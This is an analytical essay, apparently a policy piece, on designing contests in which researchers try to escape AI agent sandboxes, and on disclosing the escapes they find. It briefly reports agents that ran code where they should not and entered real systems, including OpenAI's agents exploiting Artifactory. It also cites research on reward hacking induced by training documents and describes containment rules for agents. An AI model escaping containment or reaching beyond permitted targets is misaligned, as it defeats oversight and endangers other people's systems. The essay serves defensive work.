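Exploit brokers buy working attacks and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish price lists. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for an escape from VMware ESXi or Microsoft's Hyper-V. In 2024 its rival Crowdfense listed up to $3 million for an attack on Chrome. By comparison, Pwn2Own Berlin offered $150,000 for ESXi and $250,000 for Hyper-V in 2025, and Google pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain. The brokers' lists advertise maximums, so the gap between what brokers and these programs actually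 pay may be smaller. Both lists were published before coding agents became targets.

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, cite earlier research showing that prices in criminal markets are comparable to legitimate bounties or higher. A prize can compete with criminal buyers more easily than with a government buyer.

Contest organisers probably can't outbid the top brokers, and it isn't clear that they should try. Brokers pay for secrecy and exclusive use. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that better rewards make reporting a flaw more attractive but do not remove the value of stealth to an attacker.

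Outside demand for a flaw also depends on the component it affects. Thousands of companies run Linux, so an escape through its kernel has many potential buyers. A flaw in a proxy that only Anthropic uses is worth much less to a broker, particularly if exploiting it requires code already running inside Anthropic's sandbox. A developer can probably buy flaws in its own components for less than flaws in shared ones.

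Paying a reward for an exploit doesn't guarantee that the finder hasn't also sold it to someone else. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 for a zero-day in one of its products, then discovered that attackers had been exploiting it before the report arrived. Sophos doesn't have enough evidence to tie the reporter to the attacks. An entrant in an escape contest could also sell an exploit elsewhere, and the organiser would have little way of knowing.

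### How prize rules steer the search

If the first success takes the whole prize, each entrant can expect to win less as more rivals attempt the same target. Because ZDI drew lots for the order in Cork, two teams with reliable exploits for the same $40,000 target could each expect $20,000 on average, and four teams could each expect $10,000. This competition pushes entrants towards neglected targets, which can be useful. But a developer trying to learn how many holes it has would do better to pay for later wins too, as ZDI did in Berlin.

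A fixed prize pool like Vercel's limits what the organiser spends, but the money may run out before entrants who find flaws late can be paid. Worse, the contest would then end just as the organiser had learned that flaws were plentiful. Vercel's pool was large enough to make this unlikely, but a smaller company could reserve some money for the final days.

Severity tiers seem to influence where people look for flaws. After Google raised its rewards, mainly for flaws in its most sensitive systems, Wang and colleagues saw a shift towards those systems and away from a less sensitive tier.

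Paying for partial results gets flaws fixed sooner. In 2014 Chrome began letting people report a vulnerability first and send the exploit later. Willis (2014) explained that Google could then patch earlier and the finder could claim the flaw before anyone else reported it. An escape contest could likewise pay a modest sum for one confirmed step and the rest on completion. Vercel required a live demonstration, which kept out speculative reports but gave entrants with a partial escape no reason to share it.

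Duplicate reports cause more resentment than almost anything else, because a person can do months of good work and earn nothing. Sridhar and Ng point out that slow repairs make this worse, since others can keep finding the same flaw until it is fixed. Vercel's list of known flaws at least warned people before they started.

Maillart and colleagues describe a more unusual proposal, in which the reward starts low and rises until somebody claims it. A participant who waits can earn more but risks losing the prize to a rival. In an escape contest, the size of the reward when someone claims it would also be a rough measure of how hard the escape was to find. Participants could still collude to wait, or hold an escape back while users stayed exposed.

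Some reformers would pay good researchers even when they find nothing. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) objects that a bounty with invited participants and guaranteed pay is hardly different from hiring a consultancy. Trail of Bits is a consultancy and so has an interest in the argument, but the objection is reasonable. Grants are still useful in a contest because an organiser can ask the recipients to record what they tried, whereas most unsuccessful entrants never report their attempts.

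### Who should decide whether an entry won

Vercel judged the attacks on its own product. There is no sign that it abused this role, but a developer that has advertised its sandbox as secure has a reason to call a successful entry a duplicate or rate it as only medium severity.

ZDI is in a better position to judge impartially. Its owner, Trend Micro, sells security products, but ZDI has little reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, and Trend Micro calls it "vendor-agnostic". ZDI's rules make it the sole judge of success, with no outside appeal. Entrants accept this largely because ZDI has run these contests for years and would lose participants if it cheated.

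An AI developer hosting its first contest has no such record to rely on. It could remove most of the discretion by planting a secret outside the sandbox and having an independent referee confirm whether an entrant retrieved it. To handle duplicates, it could give the referee a sealed list of known flaws before the contest opens, then reject an entry as already known only if the flaw is on that list or an earlier entrant has reported it. Severity will always require some judgement, which government institutes could help with, as AISI and its American counterpart did with appeals in Gray Swan's 2025 contest.

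The referee should also approve the announcement of the result. Honest judging doesn't help customers much if the developer then describes three partial escapes as "no successful attacks" in its press release.

### Reports written by machines

People can now use a language model to write a convincing vulnerability report in minutes without having found anything. The number of reports in the queue at Bugcrowd, a bounty platform, rose by 334 percent in three weeks, according to Oyama and colleagues. Sophos engineers once spent part of a weekend trying to reproduce a vivid report that turned out to be fabricated.

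The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring files, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had acknowledged months earlier that even reducing the reward would put off some highly skilled researchers. GitHub first tightened its rules, requiring a working demonstration with each report from May 2026. By 24 July, Hale reported, it had split its bounty into a public and a private scheme. Such a split lets a company respond quickly to trusted researchers while still accepting reports from strangers.

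Other programmes have tried caps and deposits. Immunefi limits new researchers to one report a day until one of their reports earns money. Cantina takes a deposit with each submission and keeps it if the report is spam. HackerOne's programme for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript, blocks researchers without a track record.

These rules burden researchers but not attackers. Oyama and colleagues model a race between the two to find serious flaws. In their main example, making participation more expensive cuts the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If checking reports costs the company nothing, its total cost from breaches and bounties rises by 9 percent. If checking is expensive enough, the company is better off, but that threshold is higher for companies that would suffer more from a breach. These results come from a model, not from observed programmes, but they suggest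 that a developer with dangerous agents to contain should be slow to turn researchers away.

Requiring proof is less harmful than excluding people, though it can backfire too. Oyama and colleagues mention that reviewers dismissed some reports of leaked private keys because the finders hadn't shown that the keys could be abused. Showing this would have meant attacking someone's live system.

An escape contest can avoid most of this. A fabricated report won't contain the planted secret that entrants must retrieve, so software can reject it before an engineer reads it. Sophos wants to automate checks of ordinary reports similarly, by replaying each claimed attack against a clean copy of the product. Genuine reports may become the bigger burden. Sophos expects AI to find a steady stream of real, exploitable flaws, and an organiser would then need enough engineers to fix them all.

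### Entrants who bring their own agents

Banning AI from an escape contest would be hard to enforce, and an effective ban would have kept out the entry that beat Vercel's sandbox. But any agent that wins is running code somewhere it shouldn't be. If the target is a live service, the agent may be able to reach other people's data. Over the summer, several agents that ran code where they shouldn't have went on to enter real systems.

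The safest rule would separate the search for an exploit from its demonstration. Entrants could let their agents search freely on isolated copies of the target. Only a finished exploit that a person has read and starts by hand would be run against the live service. The format is familiar from Pwn2Own, but it wouldn't work for components that entrants can't copy, such as a developer's private proxy. The organiser would have to provide machines with no customers on them for those components.

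Whichever machines the agents use, some further conditions seem reasonable:

- The entrant confines the agent to a list of exact addresses. A company name isn't precise enough, as the mix-up at Irregular showed.
- The agent stops as soon as it retrieves the planted secret, and a person decides what happens next.
- Someone who can shut the agent down is watching whenever it runs, and the organiser can cut its access as well.
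- The entrant keeps complete logs and hands them over with any claim for a prize.

Gray Swan requires a person to operate each agent, which addresses some of this. Trend Micro makes entrants cover any third-party claims arising from the contest, but that doesn't prevent the damage. An organiser should probably exclude anyone whose agent goes beyond the permitted targets, even if the agent also found a valid escape, because a large enough prize would otherwise make carelessness worthwhile.

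### When nobody wins

Suppose 30 teams attack a sandbox for two weeks and none gets out. Assume for the moment that the teams work independently and that each has the same chance, *p*, of succeeding. The chance that one team fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 30 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which 30 failures would happen just 5 percent of the time:

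(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Each team's chance of success could therefore be as high as about 9.5 percent without making the result very surprising. Dividing three by the number of teams gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

The risk of escape could still be substantial. If the true chance were 9.5 percent, ten more teams of the same ability would have a 63 percent chance of at least one escape. One team that kept trying, with the same chance every two weeks, would have a 93 percent chance of getting out within a year. To lower the bound to 1 percent, the organiser would need 299 teams to try and all of them to fail.

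The assumptions also fail, nearly always in the direction that makes the sandbox look too good. Teams read the same articles and use the same AI models, so 30 of them may amount to far fewer independent attempts. Some people register and then do very little. The bound rises quickly as the number of real attempts falls:

| Independent, serious attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the chance of success |
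|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 3 | 63% |

Ability is also very uneven. Sridhar and Ng cite a finding that the top 7 percent of HackerOne's hunters made nearly 40 percent of its valid submissions. Childs reports that one team, DEVCORE, won $505,000 of the $1,298,250 in prize money in Berlin in 2026. If the attempts are independent, the 9.5 percent bound on the average team's chance of escape still holds despite this unevenness. But a developer has to worry about the best attackers. If only three of the 30 teams were capable of an escape, the upper bound for teams like them is 63 percent.

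Organisers also see only the escapes that people submit. If half the teams that succeeded would keep quiet and sell to a broker, the bound from 30 teams reporting no escape rises to 19 percent, double the original. The result applies only to the version people attacked and the time they had to attack it. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* describes a prize that a hacker eventually claimed, after earlier reports that the server had held out.

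If nobody wins the contest, the organiser can still be fairly confident that the sandbox had no easy way out, provided it knows that at least a handful of capable people really tried. If a competent team would find a particular hole half the time, the chance that 30 independent attempts would all miss it is about one in a billion. Even five serious attempts would all miss it only 3 percent of the time. The grants and the records of failed attempts are valuable because they give the organiser evidence of work rather than just a count of registrations.

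The organiser could learn more by planting flaws in a separate copy of the sandbox, away from any customers, without telling entrants which copy they are attacking. If entrants find eight out of ten planted flaws and no real ones, they were evidently looking hard, and they would probably have found a real flaw of similar difficulty. If they find only one out of ten, their failure to break the sandbox is very weak evidence that it is secure. The method depends on planting flaws that resemble real ones, but the flaws engineers can imagine may be easier to find than those they have missed.

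## When to publish an escape technique

When an entrant breaks out, the organiser has a working escape technique that may also succeed on other companies' machines, and it must decide who learns how the technique works and when. The usual approach in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker first and nobody publishes the details until the maker has released a fix or a deadline has passed.

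### What each deadline is meant to force

ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how makers should receive reports and what their advisories should contain, but it sets no deadline for repairs. The people who find flaws set most deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in widely used software, helped make 90 days the norm.

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, its researchers let software makers choose when flaws were published. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, and only 95 had become public before users could get a fix. Makers may have become faster for other reasons too, but few miss a deadline once they have one.

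ZDI sets a 90-day deadline after Pwn2Own to press the maker to write a fix. In 2021 Project Zero began waiting 30 days after a fix before publishing the details, to give users time to install it (Willis, 2021). Google allows only seven days when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, because they compromise more devices each day it stays secret and unpatched.

Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days on 13 November 2026. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero would now publish exactly 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix existed. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. A fixed date rewards makers for shipping fixes quickly, because users have 80 days to install a fix shipped on day 10 before the details appear, but only one day if it ships on day 89. Project Zero is shortening the limit in stages because makers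 warned that a sudden cut would expose flaws they couldn't fix in time, and that some companies might stop trying.

Thirty days looks achievable for some of the software that contains agents. *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of its reports, shows that the five Linux kernel flaws fixed in 2026 took between 7 and 31 days. Oracle took 36 days to fix five flaws in VirtualBox. Phone makers were much slower, and five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. For the kernel, though, the list shows only when Linux had a fix, not when the companies running Linux installed it.

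Anthropic made a similar cut three days after Project Zero. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will give other companies 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious ones and 45 days to fix the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days. In the past, it has left some serious flaws unpublished after the 90 days had passed and given their maintainers another 30.

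Anthropic makes no comparable promise to researchers who report an escape from Claude Code. A developer that hosts an escape contest could reasonably accept the same deadline it sets for others.

### The Tianfu Cup

A disclosure deadline does little for users if somebody attacks them before it expires, so much depends on who has the exploit until then. The worst known example comes from a public contest.

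Chinese teams' share of the prize money at Pwn2Own rose from 13 percent in 2014 to nearly 80 percent in 2017, according to Lawfare. That year Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, criticised researchers for taking their discoveries abroad. He said the researchers and their knowledge should stay in China to preserve the "strategic value" of zero-days, Threatpost reports. China then stopped its researchers from entering foreign contests, and no Chinese team competed at Pwn2Own in 2018. That November, China held its own contest, the Tianfu Cup, with more than $1 million in prizes.

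Qixun Zhao of Qihoo 360 won the top prize, $200,000, for an exploit that took control of a fully updated iPhone. Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. In August, Google published an analysis of a campaign that had been hacking iPhones, and news organisations then reported that the targets were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people whom the Chinese government persecutes.

Some parts of this story are much better established than others:

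- **Documented.** Attackers used an exploit very similar to Zhao's before Apple released its fix. Google and Apple both published evidence of this. Apple said the attack lasted about two months, which matches the gap between the contest and the fix.
- **Reported from unnamed sources.** US government surveillance caught the exploit in use against Uyghurs, and it matched the one from the contest. This comes from a 2021 article in MIT Technology Review, which Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs* quotes at length. The magazine also reported that Apple had reached the same conclusion. Apple and Google declined to comment.
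- **Inferred.** Someone connected with the contest passed the exploit to Chinese intelligence. US officials drew this conclusion, but nobody has published a record of the handover.

Zhao denied any involvement and told the magazine he couldn't remember who had received his code. He also suggested that the attackers had used it only after the fix, which contradicts what Google and Apple found. The timing makes a coincidence unlikely, but a theft from the organisers or from Qihoo 360 would fit the documented facts about as well as a deliberate handover.

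Later evidence strengthens the suspicion that such handovers were routine. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025) describes chat records, apparently leaked from the Chinese security firm i-Soon, in which employees discuss a request to the Ministry of Public Security, the national police, for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council, who studied the records, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. In March 2025, US authorities charged several i-Soon employees with hacking on behalf of Chinese intelligence. China rejects the allegations.

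A 2018 regulation required participants in Chinese contests to report their findings to the government first. In July 2021, three Chinese agencies published broader rules that extended the reporting requirement beyond contests and took effect that September (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). The rules require giving the state details of a flaw within two days of a report, and they restrict publishing before the maker has had a reasonable chance to fix it, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

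Accounts differ on who has this duty. Insurance Journal describes it as covering whatever Chinese researchers find, but the regulation sets the two-day limit for companies that make network products and only encourages researchers to report. China's foreign ministry says the rules are meant to prevent leaks and explicitly support telling foreign makers directly. According to The Record's summary, Cary and Del Rosso's report shows that details of the flaws reach state-sponsored hackers, who then exploit them.

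A ban on publishing before a fix resembles ordinary coordinated disclosure, but it becomes dangerous when researchers must also send their findings to a government with its own hackers. The United States doesn't force researchers to hand over what they find, but its agencies also keep zero-days. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools allegedly stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA).

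China revived the Tianfu Cup in January 2026 under the Ministry of Public Security. According to VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*, no public results followed. If that is right, foreign manufacturers are even less likely than before to learn which of their products contestants hacked.

An AI developer that collects escapes also becomes a target for theft, so it should hold as few unfixed escapes as possible. For flaws in other people's software, it could follow Google's kernel programme and not receive the details until there is a fix. The developer could also require entrants to declare whether an employer or a law obliges them to share the exploit with anyone else. Some would lie, but honest researchers would know before they started that they might have to choose between two obligations.

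### How long a secret lasts

Keeping an escape technique secret protects users only while nobody else knows it. Two 2017 studies of how often independent researchers find the same flaw produced very different estimates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept secret. On average, a flaw lasted almost seven years before the public learned of it. Outsiders had found and disclosed less than 1 percent of the flaws after 90 days and about 5.7 percent after a year.

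Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked at more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They estimated that at least two people independently discovered 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. For Android the figure was already about 20 percent after 90 days. (This Schneier is the same cryptographer who had criticised cracking contests in 1998.)

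Much of the difference comes from the source of the flaws. RAND's private group wanted exploits that would last, so it had good reason to prefer obscure flaws. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports for popular products with busy bounty programmes, where many people search the same code with similar tools. RAND also counted a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so it missed rediscoveries reported privately to the maker. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and kept it secret.

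A microVM escape is probably more like RAND's exploits, while a flaw in a coding agent is probably more like the browser bugs. Half of the working exploits against coding agents in Berlin were collisions.

Both studies predate useful AI tools for finding flaws. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though it doesn't give a rate. It reasons that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Silvanovich also believes the risk has grown, and reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year.

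Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix, by comparing the software before and after. They were already getting faster at this before AI was much help. Google's security company Mandiant estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. AI has since made the work cheap. In *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues gave a team of AI agents 841 published vulnerabilities, and the agents produced working exploits for 51 percent of them at an average cost of $2.77 each.

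By November 2026 Silvanovich considered it reasonable, "though imperfect", to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its fix is out. She based this on experience, not measurement. Anthropic seems to disagree a little, since it will still wait 30 days after a fix before publishing everything. The delay may hold back less capable attackers for a while, but it can't do much to stop those who have a good model and know which update to read.

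### One escape, two rediscovery rates

Suppose an entrant finds an escape through a component that runs on 1,000 machines, and the maker needs 90 days to fix it. If somebody else finds the same flaw during that time, they will on average find it halfway through, with 45 days left. Assume also that this person immediately attacks every machine. The expected exposure, in machine-days, is then:

chance of rediscovery × 45 days × 1,000 machines

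The low estimate uses RAND's 90-day rate of about 0.87 percent, and the high one uses the 20 percent figure for Android. The table compares keeping quiet with two kinds of early announcement. One is a warning with a workaround, such as switching off a feature, which owners take five days to apply. The other is publishing the technique when no workaround exists.

| What the organiser does | Exposure at the low rate | Exposure at the high rate |
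|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet, fix after 90 days | 390 | 9,000 |
| Keeps quiet, fix after 30 days | 43 | 1,000 |
| Warns on day one, workaround takes 5 days | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Publishes the technique on day one, no workaround | 90,000 | 90,000 |

Publishing a technique that nobody can defend against is by far the worst choice at either rate. Cutting the wait for a fix to a third makes rediscovery about a third as likely and leaves a third as many days for an attack, so the exposure falls to about a ninth. This is a good argument for the shorter deadlines, as long as makers can meet them.

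The rediscovery rate matters most when a workaround exists. In that case, an early warning is better if the chance that an attacker finds the flaw within 90 days is above 11 percent. Even at the high rediscovery rate, the chance would exceed 11 percent only if more than half of the people who rediscover a flaw were attackers. Many of the people who rediscovered flaws in Herr and colleagues' data were reporting them to the maker, so keeping quiet for a short time would often still be right. But if attackers are already using the flaw, the organiser should warn people immediately.

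The calculation also stops on the day of the fix. After that, what matters is how quickly people install it.

### Why agent containment is harder

Many providers often depend on the same isolation component. PwnEscape showed this with a flaw that was found on Vercel's service but also threatened most large clouds. The host of a contest can't protect everyone from such a flaw by repairing its own machines. A fix may also have to pass through several companies. Willis (2025) uses the term "upstream patch gap" for the delay between the original maker having a fix and other companies adding it to their products. A developer that rents its machines may have to wait for both the Linux supplier and the cloud provider.

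Project Zero responded by announcing within about a week that it had reported a flaw, naming the maker, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details, so that companies further down the chain know to expect an update. Willis argues that attackers learn little from such a notice, since everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. They may learn more when the notice names a small program like Firecracker, because the name alone narrows the search considerably. If the announcement said that somebody had won an escape prize, attackers would also learn that the flaw was worth finding.

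When a coding agent runs on customers' own computers, its developer can't assume that shipping a fix has made users safe. Some users deliberately keep an old version, and several companies have paid for reports of flaws in their agents without issuing advisories.

By contrast, if the flaw is in a network proxy that exists only on the developer's servers, the developer could publish a full account the day after repairing it, because nobody else is running the faulty version. The only real risk is that a competitor's proxy has the same flaw, and a private warning a few weeks before publication would remove most of that risk.

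### Could published escapes teach the models?

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, so a detailed account of a sandbox escape could end up in the training data of a model that will later run in a sandbox. Other software doesn't pose this risk because it doesn't learn from published escape techniques.

There is evidence for parts of this worry, namely that safety research gets into training data and can visibly affect a model's behavior. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes an early version of the model that had trained on published transcripts from an experiment about deception and sometimes behaved as though it were in that experiment.

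Descriptions of bad behaviour can also encourage it. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented documents about AI systems that cheat to get high scores. Models trained on documents describing Claude as often cheating became more likely to cheat, even though the documents contained no worked examples. Ordinary training afterwards removed the most serious effects.

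O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite approach in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text related to biological weapons from the training data of fairly small models. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and made them hard to teach, even when someone deliberately tried. But they could still use the information when it appeared in their input. An agent with internet access could likewise read about an escape it had never been trained on.

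Nobody appears to have shown that a published sandbox escape made any model better at escaping, or more likely to try. Any effect may also be small. A technique for a fixed flaw works only where someone has neglected to update, as OpenAI had before the container breakout of July 2026, and a strong model may be able to find new flaws without studying old ones.

The worry justifies precautions that take little effort. An organiser can put a distinctive string of characters in each write-up so that developers can find the write-up and remove it from their training data. Researchers already protect test questions this way. A developer can exclude its own write-ups from its own training but can't make competitors do the same. The remaining risk is a weak reason to withhold an escape from the engineers who need to defend against it, because they would certainly lose the details, while nobody has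 measured the benefit of withholding them.

### How much to tell, and whom

An organiser has roughly four options once it has a confirmed escape:

| Option | What it gives defenders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full details with the fix | They can test the fix and look for related flaws | Attackers can copy the technique on machines not yet updated |
| Full details after a delay | The same, but later | Attackers may have worked it out from the fix |
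| Advisory only | They know what to update and which past period to check | Nobody outside can tell whether the fix is complete |
| Restricted sharing | Selected companies can prepare before attackers hear of it | Leaks, and continued exposure for everyone left out |

Project Zero makes the best case for eventually publishing everything. Attackers study fixes because a working exploit is valuable to them, but defenders can rarely put in the same effort, so secrecy after a fix mostly hurts defenders. Published details also help other researchers find groups of related flaws. Google restricted io_uring because of exploits it had studied in full, and an advisory listing version numbers would not have given it enough information to make that decision.

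Project Zero has also argued that publishing the occasional unfixed flaw hardly helps attackers, because it usually releases only one part of an exploit chain and turning that into an attack takes much more work. I don't think this argument applies to an escape contest, where a winner typically submits a complete, working exploit. Project Zero itself acknowledges that criminals may quickly reuse full chains. Its argument also dates from before AI agents could write an exploit for a few dollars or less.

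Restricted sharing is hard to manage, though it seems well suited to a flaw that threatens many clouds. Project Zero says sharing reports under an embargo has led to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Its longest delay was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in computer processors that weakened the isolation between programs. The companies involved had planned to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and guessed much about them, and the announcement came six days early. Smaller cloud providers that had not been told had to react without preparation.

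For most escapes, a combination would work better than any single option. The host could privately warn the affected providers while the maker prepares a fix, issue an advisory the day the fix is released, and publish full details a few weeks later. It should announce this schedule before the contest, so nobody can suspect it of delaying an embarrassing result. The schedule also has to cover entrants the host rejects, since some of those rejected at Pwn2Own Berlin posted their findings online.

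### The cryptography statement of December 2026

A company may decide to publish very little about a weakness it finds. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) doesn't name any algorithm, and the companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

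They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. They advise moving quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and don't share these weaknesses. The NSA had called for this three days earlier.

The secrecy makes sense because the weaknesses are in the mathematics. No company can repair them with an update, so everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected this to take them several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing after 90 days would have given attackers the techniques long before most organisations could protect themselves.

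In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack on a new digital signature scheme and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so Anthropic could explain both in detail. The same distinction makes sense for escape techniques. One that works only on a sandbox built for a contest is safe to publish immediately.

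The December approach has drawbacks. Because the companies don't say which algorithms are weak, the owner of a system can't judge how urgently to replace it. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the statement appeared. Partial information may have made that worse, although full details might have caused much more alarm.

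This case also uncomfortably resembles the Tianfu Cup, because a government with its own hackers learned of unfixed weaknesses before the public did. It differs substantially in that the companies chose to report, and the government publicly urged people to switch to safer methods, which would be odd if it mainly wanted to exploit the old ones. But outsiders can't check how the NSA uses what it knows.

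This precedent applies to very few escapes. A hardware flaw that only new processors can fix might justify similar secrecy, but a hole in a firewall or a kernel does not, because a fix takes days or weeks. Even for the cryptography, the secrecy may not last long, since two companies found weaknesses independently and point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research.

### Where to report, and the law

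Contest entrants know where to report an escape technique. Someone who finds one outside a contest may not know whom to tell, especially if it affects several developers. The Next Web notes that flaws in AI agents have no established disclosure process, unlike ordinary software flaws.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would describe flaws on a standard form. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover much more than conventional security bugs and would promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company it concerns.

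The centre would be most useful for behavioural attacks, which often work on several companies' models. It would probably have sent Anthropic's competitors the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's contest. It would add less for kernel flaws, because Linux already has a security team and a private mailing list where suppliers can prepare fixes together. The centre would also hold a large collection of unfixed flaws, so it would need strict limits on who could see them and how long it kept them.

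Legal protection matters because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive. Contest rules give entrants permission, but only for the listed targets and usually only until the closing date. Someone who tests the fix a month later may have no protection. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration can withdraw it.

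Researchers also have reason to worry about unwritten rules. In June 2026 the US government took action against Anthropic after Amazon reported a jailbreak that let one of Anthropic's models write demonstrations of software flaws. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) says the dispute soon became a question of whether the government was creating "unwritten rules for AI security research". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said they involved prompts for defensive work. People will be slower to report a flaw if they can't predict how officials will respond. A host can't control what officials do, but it can promise in writing not to sue people who follow its rules, and can extend the promise to anyone who tests the fixes after the contest.

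The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act limits how long a maker can stay silent about a security flaw. From 11 September 2026, a maker that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also inform affected users. From December 2027, makers will have to publish information about the flaws they fix, although in justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to update. Under that rule, Anthropic could probably no longer fix a hole in Claude Code's sandbox without publishing an advisory.

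The European duty is much narrower than China's because it covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Dozens of security experts still objected to an early draft in a 2023 open letter, warning that governments would accumulate details of unfixed flaws, which could leak or be misused. The final law lets the national team delay sharing a report with other countries when doing so would be risky.

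An escape found in a contest wouldn't normally trigger the 24-hour duty, since the Act's preamble exempts flaws found in good-faith testing. An escape by an agent acting on its own is harder to classify, because the Act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission, presumably meaning a person. OpenAI's agents exploited Artifactory about two months before the duty began, so regulators haven't had to decide whether such an agent counts as a malicious actor.
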